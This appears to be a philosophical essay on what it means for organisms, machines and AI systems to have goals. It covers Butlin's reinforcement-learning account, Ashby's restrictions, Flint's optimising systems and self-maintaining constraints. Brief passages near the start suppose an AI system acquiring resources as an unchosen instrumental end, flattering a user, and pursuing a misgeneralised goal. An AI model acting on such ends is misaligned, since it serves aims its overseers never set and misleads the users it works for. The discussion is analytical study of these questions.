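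Fourie adds that imposed ends can lead to further ends that nobody chose. Aristotle called a thing *hypothetically necessary* if it is needed for a given end, as bricks and beams are needed for a house. Suppose training rewards an AI system for planning far ahead, and a company then uses it where resources are scarce. Acquiring resources may become necessary for what the system was trained to do, even though no designer specified it as a goal.

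This is a good reason to doubt that "the designer's purpose" identifies a single goal for such a system. But we can't tell from the account which of the imposed ends a particular action serves. If a chatbot flatters a user, it might be serving the training objective, the company's wish to keep customers or the user's wish for praise. We would have to find out how the flattery came about, and training is an obvious place to look.

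### Can training count as selection?

Butlin argues that training can give a machine functions much as natural selection gives them to organisms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights that produce bad results and keeps those that produce good ones. The weights that remain are thus present because of their effects, as hearts are. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback and natural selection can both create functions.

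But Butlin thinks that only some kinds of training create goals. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning, in which it assigned a probability to each category for a given picture, and an algorithm then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more likely. Through this training, parts of AlexNet acquired functions, such as helping to recognise pandas. But its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow. Butlin concludes that AlexNet has functions but no goal.

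Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. DQN received no correct answers. After each move it received only the new state of the screen and a reward, which was the change in the score. It estimated the value of each move, meaning the total future reward to expect after making it, and corrected its estimates using the formula

error = *R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

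Here *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for making move *a* in state *s*, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best move in the new state. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose picking up a key earns nothing, but opening a door with it earns 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and each correction removes half the error. The first time the program opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the reward is 0, but the error is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. After enough games, the program picks up the key because doing so leads to points later.

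According to Butlin, DQN has a goal because its training is sensitive to how each move affects what happens next and favours moves that bring more reward over a whole game. We can therefore explain a move by what it contributes to an end of the whole system, as well as explaining a part by its effects.

This is still a historical account. We could record every move that DQN makes and use supervised learning to train another program to copy them. The copy would play exactly like DQN, but Butlin says that it wouldn't be an agent, because its training was sensitive only to whether it matched the recorded moves. DQN itself remains an agent even if engineers stop its training and fix its weights. Butlin also says that language models that have learned only to predict the next word aren't agents, because their outputs in training don't affect their later inputs. This reasoning doesn't apply to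 models that developers then train by reinforcement learning over long tasks.

The copying program raises the same difficulty as the replica falcon. If both programs pick up the key, and both would look for another route to it if a wall blocked the first, an opponent will consider them equally goal-directed. Butlin's account also requires learning, so neither a thermostat nor a robot programmed to find its way through a particular maze has a goal under it. Butlin says the account isn't meant to cover every use of the word "goal". This restriction is sensible, but it means the account can't explain what the falcon and the thermostat have in common.

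We also can't always tell from a system's training which goal it has acquired. AI researchers speak of *goal misgeneralisation* when a system stays competent but, as Fourie describes it, pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Suppose a program learns by reinforcement to reach the exit of a maze, and every training maze has a green lamp beside the exit. When the programmers later move the lamp to a dead end, the program heads for the lamp.

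If a program's goal is whatever its training rewarded, then this program is looking for the exit and making a mistake. But training also favoured heading for the lamp, because that was how the program reached the exit, so its training history fits either goal. As with the plankton under an artificial light, observers could tell what the program was following only when someone separated two things that had always gone together.

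## Is an aim a specific target or a restriction on outcomes?

One can think of a goal as a target, meaning a specific outcome to bring about, or as a restriction, which rules out some outcomes and leaves the rest open. The maze program's goal is a single place, whether that is the exit or the lamp, and once the program gets there it has nothing left to do. A thermostat's goal seems different, because any temperature from 19 to 21 °C will do and the thermostat never finishes.

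Rosenblueth and colleagues treated a goal as a target when they defined it as a final condition. But they also described feedback as signals from the goal that "restrict outputs which would otherwise go beyond the goal". So by their account, a torpedo reaches its target through a series of restrictions on its steering.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated survival as a restriction on outcomes. He considered what it means for a mouse to survive an encounter with a cat. We would say the mouse survived whether it ended up standing or crouching, with two ears or one, but not if it ended up in four pieces. Ashby listed all the states the mouse could be in and took "living mouse" to mean any state in a certain subset. The mouse survives if the encounter leaves it in that subset, and it doesn't have to reach any particular state within it.

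Ashby called the variables that mark off such a subset *essential variables*. *Design for a Brain* (1952) explains that one can find them by making a large change in a variable and watching what follows. If a man's hair goes from four inches long to one, little else happens, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies. Ashby then defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within the limits that the animal needs.

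For example, glucose should make up between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent of the blood. When the level falls too low, the liver releases glucose and the animal gets hungry. When it rises too high, the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood, and the kidneys excrete some. Ashby thought that the same account covered learned behaviour. A kitten may walk straight into a fire, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up, so its position varies while its skin stays at a comfortable temperature.

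### Is the goal one requirement or all of them?

The economist Herbert Simon reached a similar view by studying how people in organisations make decisions. In "On the Concept of Organizational Goal" (1964), he argued that an acceptable course of action usually has to meet a set of requirements, and that it is largely arbitrary which of them we call the goal. One of his examples was finding the cheapest diet that provides enough calories, vitamins and minerals. Low cost seems to be the goal here, and good nutrition a constraint. But a shopper who wanted the most nourishing diet for a fixed sum would call nutrition the goal and cost the constraint, and might buy the same food. Simon concluded that it often makes more sense to treat the whole set of requirements as the goal.

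Simon, however, kept goals separate from constraints when he defined rationality in economics. He called behaviour rational if it suits given goals within the limits imposed by given conditions and constraints. The two positions are compatible if "constraint" has two meanings. The price of bread is a limit the shopper can't change, whereas "enough vitamin C" is a requirement the shopper has adopted, and only adopted requirements belong to the goal. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) similarly distinguished a thing's purpose from the environment in which it has to achieve that purpose.

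A shopper's budget could reflect a lack of cash or a requirement to keep the bill down. One could find out which by giving the shopper more money. Spending will probably rise if the shopper had run out of cash, but it may stay the same if keeping the bill down was a requirement.

### Counting the excluded outcomes

Targets and restrictions are both subsets of the possible outcomes, so we can compare them by counting the outcomes each allows. Suppose a machine controls the temperature, humidity and light in a greenhouse, each of which has four possible levels, and that all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 outcomes would be equally likely without the machine. A goal that allows *k* of these outcomes is worth log<sub>2</sub>(64/*k*) bits, which is the number of times we must halve 64 to get *k*.

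| Goal | Outcomes allowed | Outcomes excluded | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right temperature | 16 | 48 | 2 |
| Right temperature and humidity | 4 | 60 | 4 |
| Right temperature, humidity and light | 1 | 63 | 6 |

The bits add because the restrictions are independent. Fixing the temperature leaves all four humidity levels equally likely. Two restrictions that each allow 16 outcomes may not be independent. Together they would allow 16 outcomes if they were identical, and none if they conflicted.

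The third goal is a single target, although it consists of three restrictions. A target is therefore a restriction that leaves only one outcome. The number of outcomes left also depends on how finely we describe them. If a better instrument divided each level of temperature, humidity and light into ten, the single target in the last row would become a set of 1,000 outcomes. Likewise, a torpedo's target is one outcome if we call it "hitting the ship", but many if we distinguish the points where the torpedo might touch the hull.

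The number of bits is also related to how many responses a system needs to achieve its goal. Suppose 64 different disturbances might affect the greenhouse and that, for any one setting of the controls, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Ashby proved that a machine with *c* different responses can't then reduce the number of outcomes below 64/*c*. He called this limit the *law of requisite variety*. The machine needs at least 4 responses to stay within a set of 16 outcomes, and at least 64 to produce the same outcome every time. Four responses are worth 2 bits and 64 are worth 6, the same as the corresponding goals.

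### What difference remains?

Even if every target is a very narrow restriction, two systems with the same set of acceptable outcomes can still differ, because one may rank the outcomes inside the set while the other treats them all alike. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wrote that a regulator can be judged by whether the outcomes fall within a set of good ones, how far they deviate on some numerical scale, or how much they vary.

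These tests can give different results. Suppose a laboratory needs a water bath at 36 to 37 °C. Bath A drifts evenly over the whole range, bath B stays at 36.5 °C, and bath C stays at 40 °C. If only being in the range matters, A and B are equally good and C fails. If we measure deviation from 36.5 °C, B is perfect, A is typically off by about 0.3 degrees and C by 3.5. If we measure only variation, B and C are both perfect. Conant and Ashby used variation in their proof, partly because it also applies to outcomes that we can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Variation would be an inadequate account of a goal, since it doesn't depend on whether the bath is at the right temperature.

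*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) describes *satisficing* as Simon's alternative to maximising. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, whereas a maximiser looks for the best one. Satisficing corresponds to the first test. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing a system's state within its acceptable range. If someone warms a bath from 36.5 to 36.8 °C and its controls cool it back down, the controls are doing more than keeping it between 36 and 37 °C.

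Whether a goal can be finished is separate from how many outcomes it allows. A falcon's chase ends when it catches the pigeon, while a thermostat never finishes. Suppose we record whether a room is warm or cold in each of six hours. There are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible records. The goal of having the room warm by the sixth hour allows 32 of them, which amounts to 1 bit. The goal of keeping it warm throughout allows only one, which amounts to 6 bits. When the outcomes are whole histories, keeping the room warm is therefore the single target, and getting it warm is the loose restriction.

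One can also describe a pursuit as keeping something constant. Ashby's example was a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The beam swings across the sky, but the angle between the beam and the aircraft stays at zero.

Restrictions can also conflict. A hot animal sweats to cool down, which uses up water, and an animal short of water sweats less. If the day is hot and dry enough, the animal can't keep both its temperature and its water within their limits, and the two restrictions don't determine how much it should sweat. It will still sweat some amount, and an experimenter could vary the heat and the supply of water to see how it trades cooling against saving water. This trade-off is part of what the animal's behaviour is directed towards, and a list of limits leaves it out. Two targets can conflict in the same way, as when a falcon sees two pigeons fly off in opposite directions.

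A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can express all of this. For a single target, it gives 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other 63. For a restriction, it gives 1 to each of 16 outcomes and 0 to the other 48. To rank the temperatures inside the bath's range, it might give lower numbers to temperatures further from 36.5 °C. To settle the animal's conflict, it might give 3 points for a safe temperature and 2 for enough water. *Goal-directedness* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001, Principia Cybernetica Web) likewise starts with a goal as a single state, extends it to a subset of acceptable states and then to a scale of preference over all states. A scale also covers goals that have no final outcome, such as getting as rich as possible.

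But a utility function doesn't determine how hard a system will try. Suppose two machines, a maximiser and a satisficer, both assign 1 to a safe temperature and 0 to anything else. With a 99 per cent chance of staying in the safe range, the maximiser would go on adding back-up heaters to reach 99.9 per cent, while the satisficer might stop. This can make a large difference to the cost of the heaters, even though both machines have the same set of acceptable outcomes and assign them the same utilities.

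### Why doesn't a railway track have a goal?

Restricting outcomes is not enough for having a goal. A railway track restricts where a train can end up, yet the track isn't aiming at anything. If a country has 64 towns and a line serves four of them, the track reduces the possible destinations from 64 to four. That is a restriction of 4 bits, the same as for the machine that controls both temperature and humidity.

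This is the main objection to defining goals as restrictions, but it applies equally to defining them as targets. A runaway train on a line that runs downhill to a single terminus will always end up in the same town, but the track still has no goal. So we can't tell whether something has a goal from how much it excludes, whether 2 bits or 6.

Restrictions are also very common in nature. Ashby claimed that all isolated systems whose present state determines the next one move towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* points out that this is an overstatement, because some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states. But many systems do settle down, and most of them, like the track, have no goal.

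One reply is that a goal-directed system must actively restore the restriction when something breaks it. If a train comes off the rails, the track does nothing to put it back. Heylighen and Joslyn similarly say that a merely stable system returns to equilibrium without effort, whereas a goal-directed system has to intervene to reach a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

The word "actively" is essential. The wheels of a train are slightly conical, so a train that drifts to one side of the track tends to roll back towards the middle. This restores a restriction, but hardly anyone would say that the wheels have the goal of staying centred. A railway that employs a crew to lift derailed trains back onto the track is a better candidate for having a goal.

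Ashby's work suggests a way to make "actively" more precise. A tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of blows to almost nothing, while a fencer without armour has to meet each thrust with a different parry. The outcomes are few in the first case because many disturbances have the same effect, and in the second because the responses vary. Ashby considered the two fundamentally the same, since both block disturbances, but we could say that only the second kind shows a goal. To test for it, we would stop the responses from varying and see whether the outcomes stay restricted. The track has no varying responses to stop, but if someone jams a thermostat's heater at one power, the room's temperature starts to follow the weather.

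This answers the objection about the track. It is less help with the conical wheels, because they arguably respond differently when the train drifts left than when it drifts right. Deciding whether that is a response or just a consequence of their shape raises the same difficulty as the marble in its bowl. The test also requires the experimenter to know which part to jam, so it isn't purely behavioural. Some theorists instead look for the source of ends in physical constraints that an organism maintains for itself. A track doesn't maintain its own constraints, so this approach excludes it too.

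### This cheese, any cheese or any food?

The main objection to treating an aim as a specific target is that a successful action always fits several targets. When the mouse in the maze gets its cheese, the target could have been this piece, cheese or food. These outcomes are nested, because every way of eating this piece is a way of eating cheese, and every way of eating cheese is a way of eating food.

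We can't tell which of these was the goal by repeating the run from other starting points or with barriers in the way. Such experiments test for plasticity and persistence, but in every successful run the mouse eats this piece of cheese, and so also eats some cheese and some food. To separate two nested goals, an experimenter has to offer an outcome that belongs to the larger set but not the smaller one.

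So the experimenter could swap the cheese for a different kind. If the mouse eats it, the goal probably wasn't that particular piece. The experimenter could then leave only bread. If a hungry mouse sniffs the bread and goes on searching, that suggests it was after cheese. If it eats the bread, that suggests any food would do, although the mouse may have been after cheese and changed its goal when it found none, like the cat that forgets the mouse when its owner offers salmon. Offering bread and cheese together helps to some extent. A mouse that takes cheese nine times out of ten but eats bread when there is nothing else seems to be after food, with cheese ranked higher.

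A lump of wax that smells of cheese could show whether the mouse relies on smell. But if the mouse bites the wax, the bite could be either its goal or a mistake, and the same is true of platelets that form a clot on a fatty deposit. Testing whether the mouse stops biting wax once it has learned that wax is not food could help show whether the bite was a mistake.

No experiment on behaviour could reveal certain other differences between goals. If someone replaces the cheese with an exact copy while the mouse isn't looking, the mouse will do the same thing whether its goal was that very piece or one just like it. And no maze could separate the goal of eating the cheese from the goal of eating it and thereby leaving one piece fewer in the world, because the mouse can't eat the cheese without leaving one piece fewer.

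Experiments can also leave many possible goals open. Suppose there are 64 kinds of food, and the mouse's goal is to eat something from a certain set of them. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible sets. If each experiment shows whether one kind belongs to the set, ten experiments leave 2<sup>54</sup> sets, or about 18 quadrillion. One of these might be "any cheese", and another "any cheese except the two kinds nobody has tried yet". We sensibly prefer the first because it is simpler, but the mouse's behaviour so far fits both.

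Treating goals as restrictions doesn't avoid this problem, since we still have to say how wide the restriction is. The thermostat that corrected equally well for a range of 19 to 21 °C and a range of 0 to 40 °C is an example. But thinking in terms of sets suggests looking for the outcomes that the system treats as interchangeable. If a mouse stops searching after eating any kind of cheese but continues after eating bread, "some cheese" is a better description of its goal than "this cheese" or "some food".

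### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint combines a set of acceptable outcomes with the requirement that the system return to them. He defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations (complete arrangements of its parts) from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way.

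His first example is a computer program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly replaces it with

*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

The correction is zero when *x*² is 2. If the guess starts at 1, the first step changes it to 1.004, and later steps bring it to about 1.414. If someone interrupts the program and changes the guess to 3, the next step gives 2.916, and later steps bring it back to about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable at random.

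The basin includes only some of the numbers the computer can store, though Flint takes it to include all of them. If someone changes the guess to −1, the program goes to −1.414, the other square root of 2. If someone changes it to 100, the corrections are so large that the guesses swing further and further away.

According to Flint, a team building a house is also an optimising system, provided the system includes the builders, the materials and the site. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning. Billiard balls rolling around a table are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle with its cap on isn't one either. The cap keeps the water in, but if a water molecule were outside, nothing would bring it back, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. The railway track fails to qualify for the same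 reason.

The definition allows more than one final state. A growing tree can end up in a huge number of shapes, and cutting off a branch changes which one it reaches, but nearly all of them are full-grown trees. The definition also doesn't require one part of the system to optimise another. Flint argues that in a tree, one can't separate what does the optimising from what it optimises.

Some systems have targets that are easy to change. Altering a few memory cells in a robot could make it carry a vase to a different place, whereas no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll somewhere else. Flint calls this *retargetability*. Ashby had similarly noticed that if a regulator can hold an outcome steady whatever the disturbance, anyone who can reset the regulator can choose the outcome. Retargetability allows us to find where in a system the content of its goal is stored. It isn't essential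 to having a goal, though, since a thermostat with its dial glued in place still regulates the room's temperature.

Flint accepts that the ball in the valley also counts as an optimising system, though only a weak one. If a robot stands by to lift the ball over barriers, the combined system can cope with many more disturbances, so it optimises more strongly. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, also accepts that the ball counts, but notes that no formal definition of an optimising system is generally agreed on. Flint doesn't offer his definition as one of goal-directedness, for which it would be too broad. He classes the tree as an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent.

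A more damaging objection is that "small" depends on how one describes the system. Suppose a system has 64 configurations and always moves to one of 16, which is a reduction of 2 bits. If we add ten switches that do nothing except return to "off" when flipped, the system has 64 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 65,536 configurations but still only 16 targets. The reduction is now 12 bits, so the system scores much higher on this measure even though the added switches are useless. One could exclude irrelevant parts, but someone would have to decide which parts are irrelevant.

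Some goals also have no target set. Flint gives the example of a person trying to make money, since a bank balance has no upper limit. One could replace the target set with a utility function and ask whether the system keeps moving to higher values despite disturbances. But *Defining optimization* mentions the argument that any sequence of choices fits some utility function, so one would need a rule for excluding contrived ones. Flint's definition also has trouble with systems that fail to reach their goals. The missile that overcorrects until it swings past every ship has no tendency to reach a ship from any starting point, so under this definition hitting ships can't be its target.

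Finally, whether something is an optimising system depends on which target one considers. Flint says that a satellite isn't one, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after being nudged into a new one. But a satellite in a low orbit passes through thin air that gradually slows it down, so from almost any such orbit, and after almost any small nudge, it ends up as ash and wreckage. The satellite is therefore an optimising system if the target is wreckage, even though that isn't its purpose.

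## Can constraints give a system its ends?

A heart's beating drives the circulation that keeps the heart alive. Several theorists argue that loops of this kind give living things ends of their own, which no designer or observer has to supply. A satellite in low orbit reliably ends up as wreckage, but it has no such loop, because becoming wreckage does nothing to keep the satellite going. These theorists describe the loops in terms of physical constraints, which limit a process as a railway track limits a train, and they ask what keeps the constraints in existence.

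The idea goes back to Kant, who noticed that the parts of an organism produce and preserve one another. As *With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains, he also thought we can make sense of this only by imagining that an idea of the whole guides the parts, as a blueprint guides a builder. The modern theories also hold that the parts produce one another, but they don't appeal to a guiding idea.

### Constraints that maintain one another

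Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, define a constraint as something that reduces the ways a process can unfold and that the process leaves unchanged over the relevant period. A sloping board constrains a ball that rolls down it. An enzyme constrains a chemical reaction because it speeds up the reaction without being consumed, unlike the starting materials.

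The ball does nothing to produce the board. Likewise, the cylinder and piston of an engine make hot gas do useful work, but people have to build and repair them. But an organism rebuilds its constraints using some of the work they make possible. Mossio and Bich call this *closure of constraints*. A set of constraints is closed when each exists partly because of what others in the set do, so that together they maintain the set. The circulation of the blood is a simplified example.

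| Constraint | What it limits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | How fast and in which direction blood flows | Oxygen from the lungs, which vessels carry to the heart muscle |
| Blood vessels | Where the blood can go | Fresh blood from the heart, which feeds the cells in their walls |
| Lungs | How gases pass between air and blood | Blood from the heart and vessels, which keeps lung tissue alive |

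The heart stays the same over a single heartbeat while the blood moves, so the heart is a constraint on the blood. But over weeks the heart replaces much of its material with what the blood brings, so it is also a product of the circulation. "Closed" means only that the constraints depend on one another in a loop, since food and air pass through the body all the time.

Mossio and Bich identify an organism's goal with its own conditions of existence. On this view, pumping is a function of the heart because it helps to maintain the body. The throbbing sound doesn't contribute to this, so it isn't a function. The goal also provides a standard for failure, since an organism whose heart pumps too weakly stops existing. The account doesn't require later events to cause earlier ones, because the heart's beating today helps it to beat tomorrow. It doesn't require a history of selection either, so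 the falcon replica that formed by chance in a swamp would have ends from the start.

Closure is less informative about particular pursuits. A chase that ends in a miss costs the falcon energy and maintains nothing. One can reply that chases like this one usually feed the bird, but that requires saying which chases count and over what period, as Boorse had to for functions. On this view, every organism also has the same ultimate goal, so we still can't tell whether the falcon is after this pigeon or any pigeon.

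Another worry is that loops are common outside biology. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lake water forms new clouds. The philosopher Georg Toepfer has argued that such cycles are teleological. Mossio and Bich disagree, because the slope of the ground directs the river and the water cycle didn't make the slope. A river does carve its own bed, but they argue that the cycle would continue without this.

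This distinction is sensible but not sharp. Animals also rely on constraints they didn't make, and Mossio and Bich require an organism to generate only *some* of its constraints. The distinction seems to depend on whether the system would stop without its own contribution. A body dies within minutes if its heart stops, but rain would keep falling if rivers stopped deepening their beds.

### Flames and chemical loops

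A candle flame passes that test. The philosopher Mark Bickhard pointed out that a flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises the wax that fuels it, and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen. If it stopped doing any of these things, it would go out. Mossio and Bich report that theorists disagree about whether a flame really constrains itself or whether outside conditions determine everything it does, but they accept that if it does constrain itself, it has an end, though only in a minimal sense. A flame has a single self-maintaining constraint rather than a network of constraints with different roles, so its parts have no functions.

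A chemical loop is a harder case because it can form a network that produces its own components. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, used one against the theory of autopoiesis, or "self-production". The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed this theory in the early 1970s. It defines a living system as a network of processes that keeps producing its own components. Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. This process, called autocatalysis, occurs without life. The loop produces its own components, yet García-Valdecasas denies that it has any ends. It lacks the boundary that Maturana and Varela required, but Varela had also said that a system is living because of its processes, not its materials. García-Valdecasas therefore thinks it may be arbitrary to exclude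 the loop for lacking a membrane.

The objection seems to apply to closure of constraints as well. A catalyst is a constraint by Mossio and Bich's definition, and in this loop each catalyst exists because of another. Mossio and Bich had replied to this point before the objection was made, writing that they knew of no clear non-living examples except theoretical and computer models. They added that a real chemical network able to keep itself going would have to be so complex that it would be close to being alive, and that they would then grant it ends.

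So the available reply is to accept the conclusion for any loop that truly maintains itself, but deny that a simple loop does. That denial is plausible, because three catalysts in a beaker keep working only while the beaker holds them together and a chemist adds raw materials. The loop produces neither the beaker nor the chemist. But a cell also needs raw materials from outside, so the difference is again one of degree.

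García-Valdecasas's deeper objection is that nothing benefits from the loop, because the new molecules of A are not the old ones and the set of molecules is only an abstraction. An organism replaces its molecules too, so García-Valdecasas needs to say what makes it a single thing that can benefit. The proposed answer is a higher-order constraint that holds the other constraints together and resists their separation. On this view closure alone is not enough, because things that support one another needn't form an individual.

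Mossio and Bich's examples give this criticism some force. They say that a multicellular organism and each of its cells are closed, and that a partnership between two species may be too. A cancer cell maintains itself at the expense of the body around it, so closure gives the cell and the body conflicting ends. That may be the right description, but it shows that "the system's own ends" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the system.

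García-Valdecasas also argues that "hearts exist because they keep the body going" may state only a necessary condition, not a purpose. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks too, but heart attacks are not their purpose. This point is weaker, since heart attacks do nothing to maintain the heart, so closure rules them out.

### The autogen

Since 2006, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon has been working on a model of the simplest system that would have such a higher-order constraint. He calls it an autogen, and it resembles a virus that needs no host. *Origins of biological teleology* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) describes the autogen as linking two processes.

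One is reciprocal catalysis, in which two catalysts produce each other. The first turns a raw material into the second. The second turns another raw material into the first and also releases a by-product. Every round leaves more catalyst than before, so the reactions speed up.

The other process is self-assembly. The by-product molecules fit together into a closed shell because of their shapes, much as the proteins of a virus's coat do.

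Each process would bring itself to an end if it ran alone. The catalysts would use up their raw materials or drift apart, and the shell molecules would join up until too few were left. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) calls such processes *terminal*. Other examples are sugar dissolving in tea and a thrown ball coming to rest.

In the autogen, catalysis and self-assembly each supply what the other needs. Self-assembly needs many shell molecules in one place, and catalysis produces them there. Catalysis needs the catalysts to stay close together, and the shell keeps them from drifting away. Each process also limits the other's tendency to use up its materials. Catalysis replaces the shell molecules that the growing shell removes from the surroundings. When the shell closes, it stops catalysis while there are still catalysts inside and raw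 materials outside.

The closed autogen is inert. If something breaks it open where there are raw materials, the catalysts start working again, produce more of themselves and more shell molecules, and a new shell forms. If the contents scatter a little first, two autogens may form instead of one. New molecules join and old ones are lost in every round, but the two processes continue to depend on each other. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call this mutual dependence the *hologenic constraint*. They contrast it with a hurricane, which uses up the temperature differences that drive it and does nothing to prevent that.

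The hologenic constraint does not obviously go beyond closure. The catalysts make the shell's molecules and the shell keeps the catalysts together, so the two already form a closed set in Mossio and Bich's sense. The model adds a way for the reaction to stop in time, which the loop in the beaker lacks. But one could describe this difference without mentioning ends. The intact shell blocks a reaction, a break removes the block, and the reaction runs until a new shell blocks it again.

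García-Valdecasas and Deacon report no laboratory version of the autogen. They call it a "molecular thought experiment" and say they have described it in enough detail for chemists to test. They also call it a proof of principle, which is fair if they mean that the account requires no mysterious life-force. But they acknowledge that the autogen can repair itself only if its catalysts make a new shell before they drift too far apart to meet. Experiments would have to show whether any real molecules can do this often enough.

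### Goals as constraints on habits

The autogen has only one end, its own continuation. Barandiaran and Rama try to explain how self-maintenance could give an animal more specific goals, such as getting a drink. They begin with habits, which also maintain themselves. Each use of a habit strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that support it, much as a river deepens the bed that channels it. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, they say, but an animal has a web of habits that depend on one another, and its most general goal is to keep that web going.

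They treat more specific goals as *second-order constraints*. Habits and skills already constrain how an animal moves, and a goal constrains which of them it uses and how they fit together. Someone who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass needs both the drink and the glass, and might get the drink from the fridge or a nearby shop. If the person can't find any ginger ale, they may settle for iced tea, because the ginger ale was a means to quenching thirst or feeling at ease at a party.

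Barandiaran and Rama picture a goal as an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to move. They point out a difficulty with this picture. If whatever state a system ends up in is its goal, nothing ever fails, and the main goal of every animal is to die. So they add conditions on the whole course of the behaviour:

- *How it starts.* The goal must shape the behaviour from the start of the action. If you come across a 50-euro note while out walking, finding it was not the goal of the walk, although picking it up is the goal of bending down.
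- *How it continues.* The animal must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method, which is roughly what others call persistence and plasticity.
- *How it ends.* Success must lead on to something else, and failure must make a difference. The animal might try again in another way, or give up and turn to a different means to some larger goal. Someone who compulsively checks a locked door, over and over, doesn't meet this condition.

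Barandiaran and Rama apply these conditions to an experiment that Jean Piaget made famous. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it there each time. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama say that the infant's goal was the toy, and that the infant made a mistake because a habit of reaching towards A conflicted with a fresh memory of the toy at B. If we went by the reach alone, we might say instead that the infant's goal was to get to A and that the infant succeeded.

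Infants' behaviour after a wrong search supports them. Infants look more at the people around them, which suggests that they expected to find something. Psychologists have also told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants then go straight to B, although little published research records what infants do after a wrong search. The same kind of evidence would help show what the cat at the mousehole is after. If the cat caught a bird there and went back to waiting, that would suggest it had been after a mouse.

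The account also allows for unreachable goals. A migrating bird may head for a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, because its habits of navigation still draw it there. But Barandiaran and Rama don't describe these attractors mathematically. Until someone specifies which variables define the attractor landscape and how to measure them, we have to infer the attractor from where the bird goes, and several attractors may fit the same flight.

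### Direction from outside

McShea and Babcock's field theory instead places the source of direction outside the system. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea argue that to explain a system's goal-directedness we need to describe the field around it as well as its mechanism. Lee and McShea explain a field as the set of outside conditions that allows something to behave persistently and plastically. For a bacterium, the field may be the gradient of a chemical spreading from food. For someone groping for a light switch in the dark, it is the surface of the wall. *Field goals* gives the example of a driverless car that follows satellite signals to its destination.

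This explains persistence. If a current pushes it off course, the bacterium is still inside the gradient and can still find its way.

People often pursue goals when nothing outside is guiding them, which looks like a counterexample. *Agency as Internal Control* answers that agents also have fields inside them, and that a thing has more agency the more internal fields it has and the more deeply they are nested. "Outside" then means outside the part the field directs. For example, a chemical gradient can be inside an embryo but outside the cells it guides.

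The main problem is that two systems in the same field can have opposite goals. If someone lights a lamp in a dark room, a moth may fly towards it while a cockroach runs away. The light is the same for both, so the difference must lie in the insects. Field theorists can say that a field counts only in relation to the thing it directs, but then we need to know how the insect works before we can say what the light directs it towards.

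Lee and McShea describe the field as "the totality of the teleologically relevant conditions". This would be circular as a definition of goal-directedness, but they say they are looking for a structure that goal-directed systems share, not a definition. The John Templeton Foundation's *Purpose Agency and Field Theory*, which describes a project to develop the theory, acknowledges that the theory needs more work on what counts as a directing field and how fields direct things.

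Critics who start from self-maintenance have a different objection. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) argues that field theory models organisms on artefacts and explains organisms' ends without reference to norms. Deacon and García-Valdecasas had already compared terminal processes to the effect of a field. They think field theory is a good account of a rock falling down a well but leaves out what is special about organisms. McShea and Babcock reply that divisions of this sort can rest on undefended assumptions.

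### Machines that don't maintain themselves

Field theory can account for a homing torpedo. The sound of the ship is the field, and if a pod of whales diverts the torpedo, it can turn back towards the ship once the whales have gone. Lee and McShea count the torpedo as goal-directed and say that their measures also apply to robots that run on AI.

According to the other three accounts, torpedoes have no ends of their own. Mossio and Bich say that an artefact's end, such as cutting for a knife, comes from its designer or user. They criticise the cybernetic tradition for ignoring this, since its definitions treat a thermostat's set temperature and an animal's body temperature alike. A torpedo also destroys itself when it succeeds, so sinking the ship can't be a way of maintaining the torpedo.

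Barandiaran and Rama allow that artefacts may be "goal-directed" towards ends that someone else has set, but not that they are genuinely teleological. An AI agent is a good test of this distinction because it can meet most of their conditions. Suppose a program has to book a flight to Rome. If the airline's website is down, it tries another. If there are no flights, it drops that plan and looks for a train. Its failures affect what it does next in ways that make sense given a larger goal. On their view, though, it lacks a fragile organisation of its own that its actions help to sustain.

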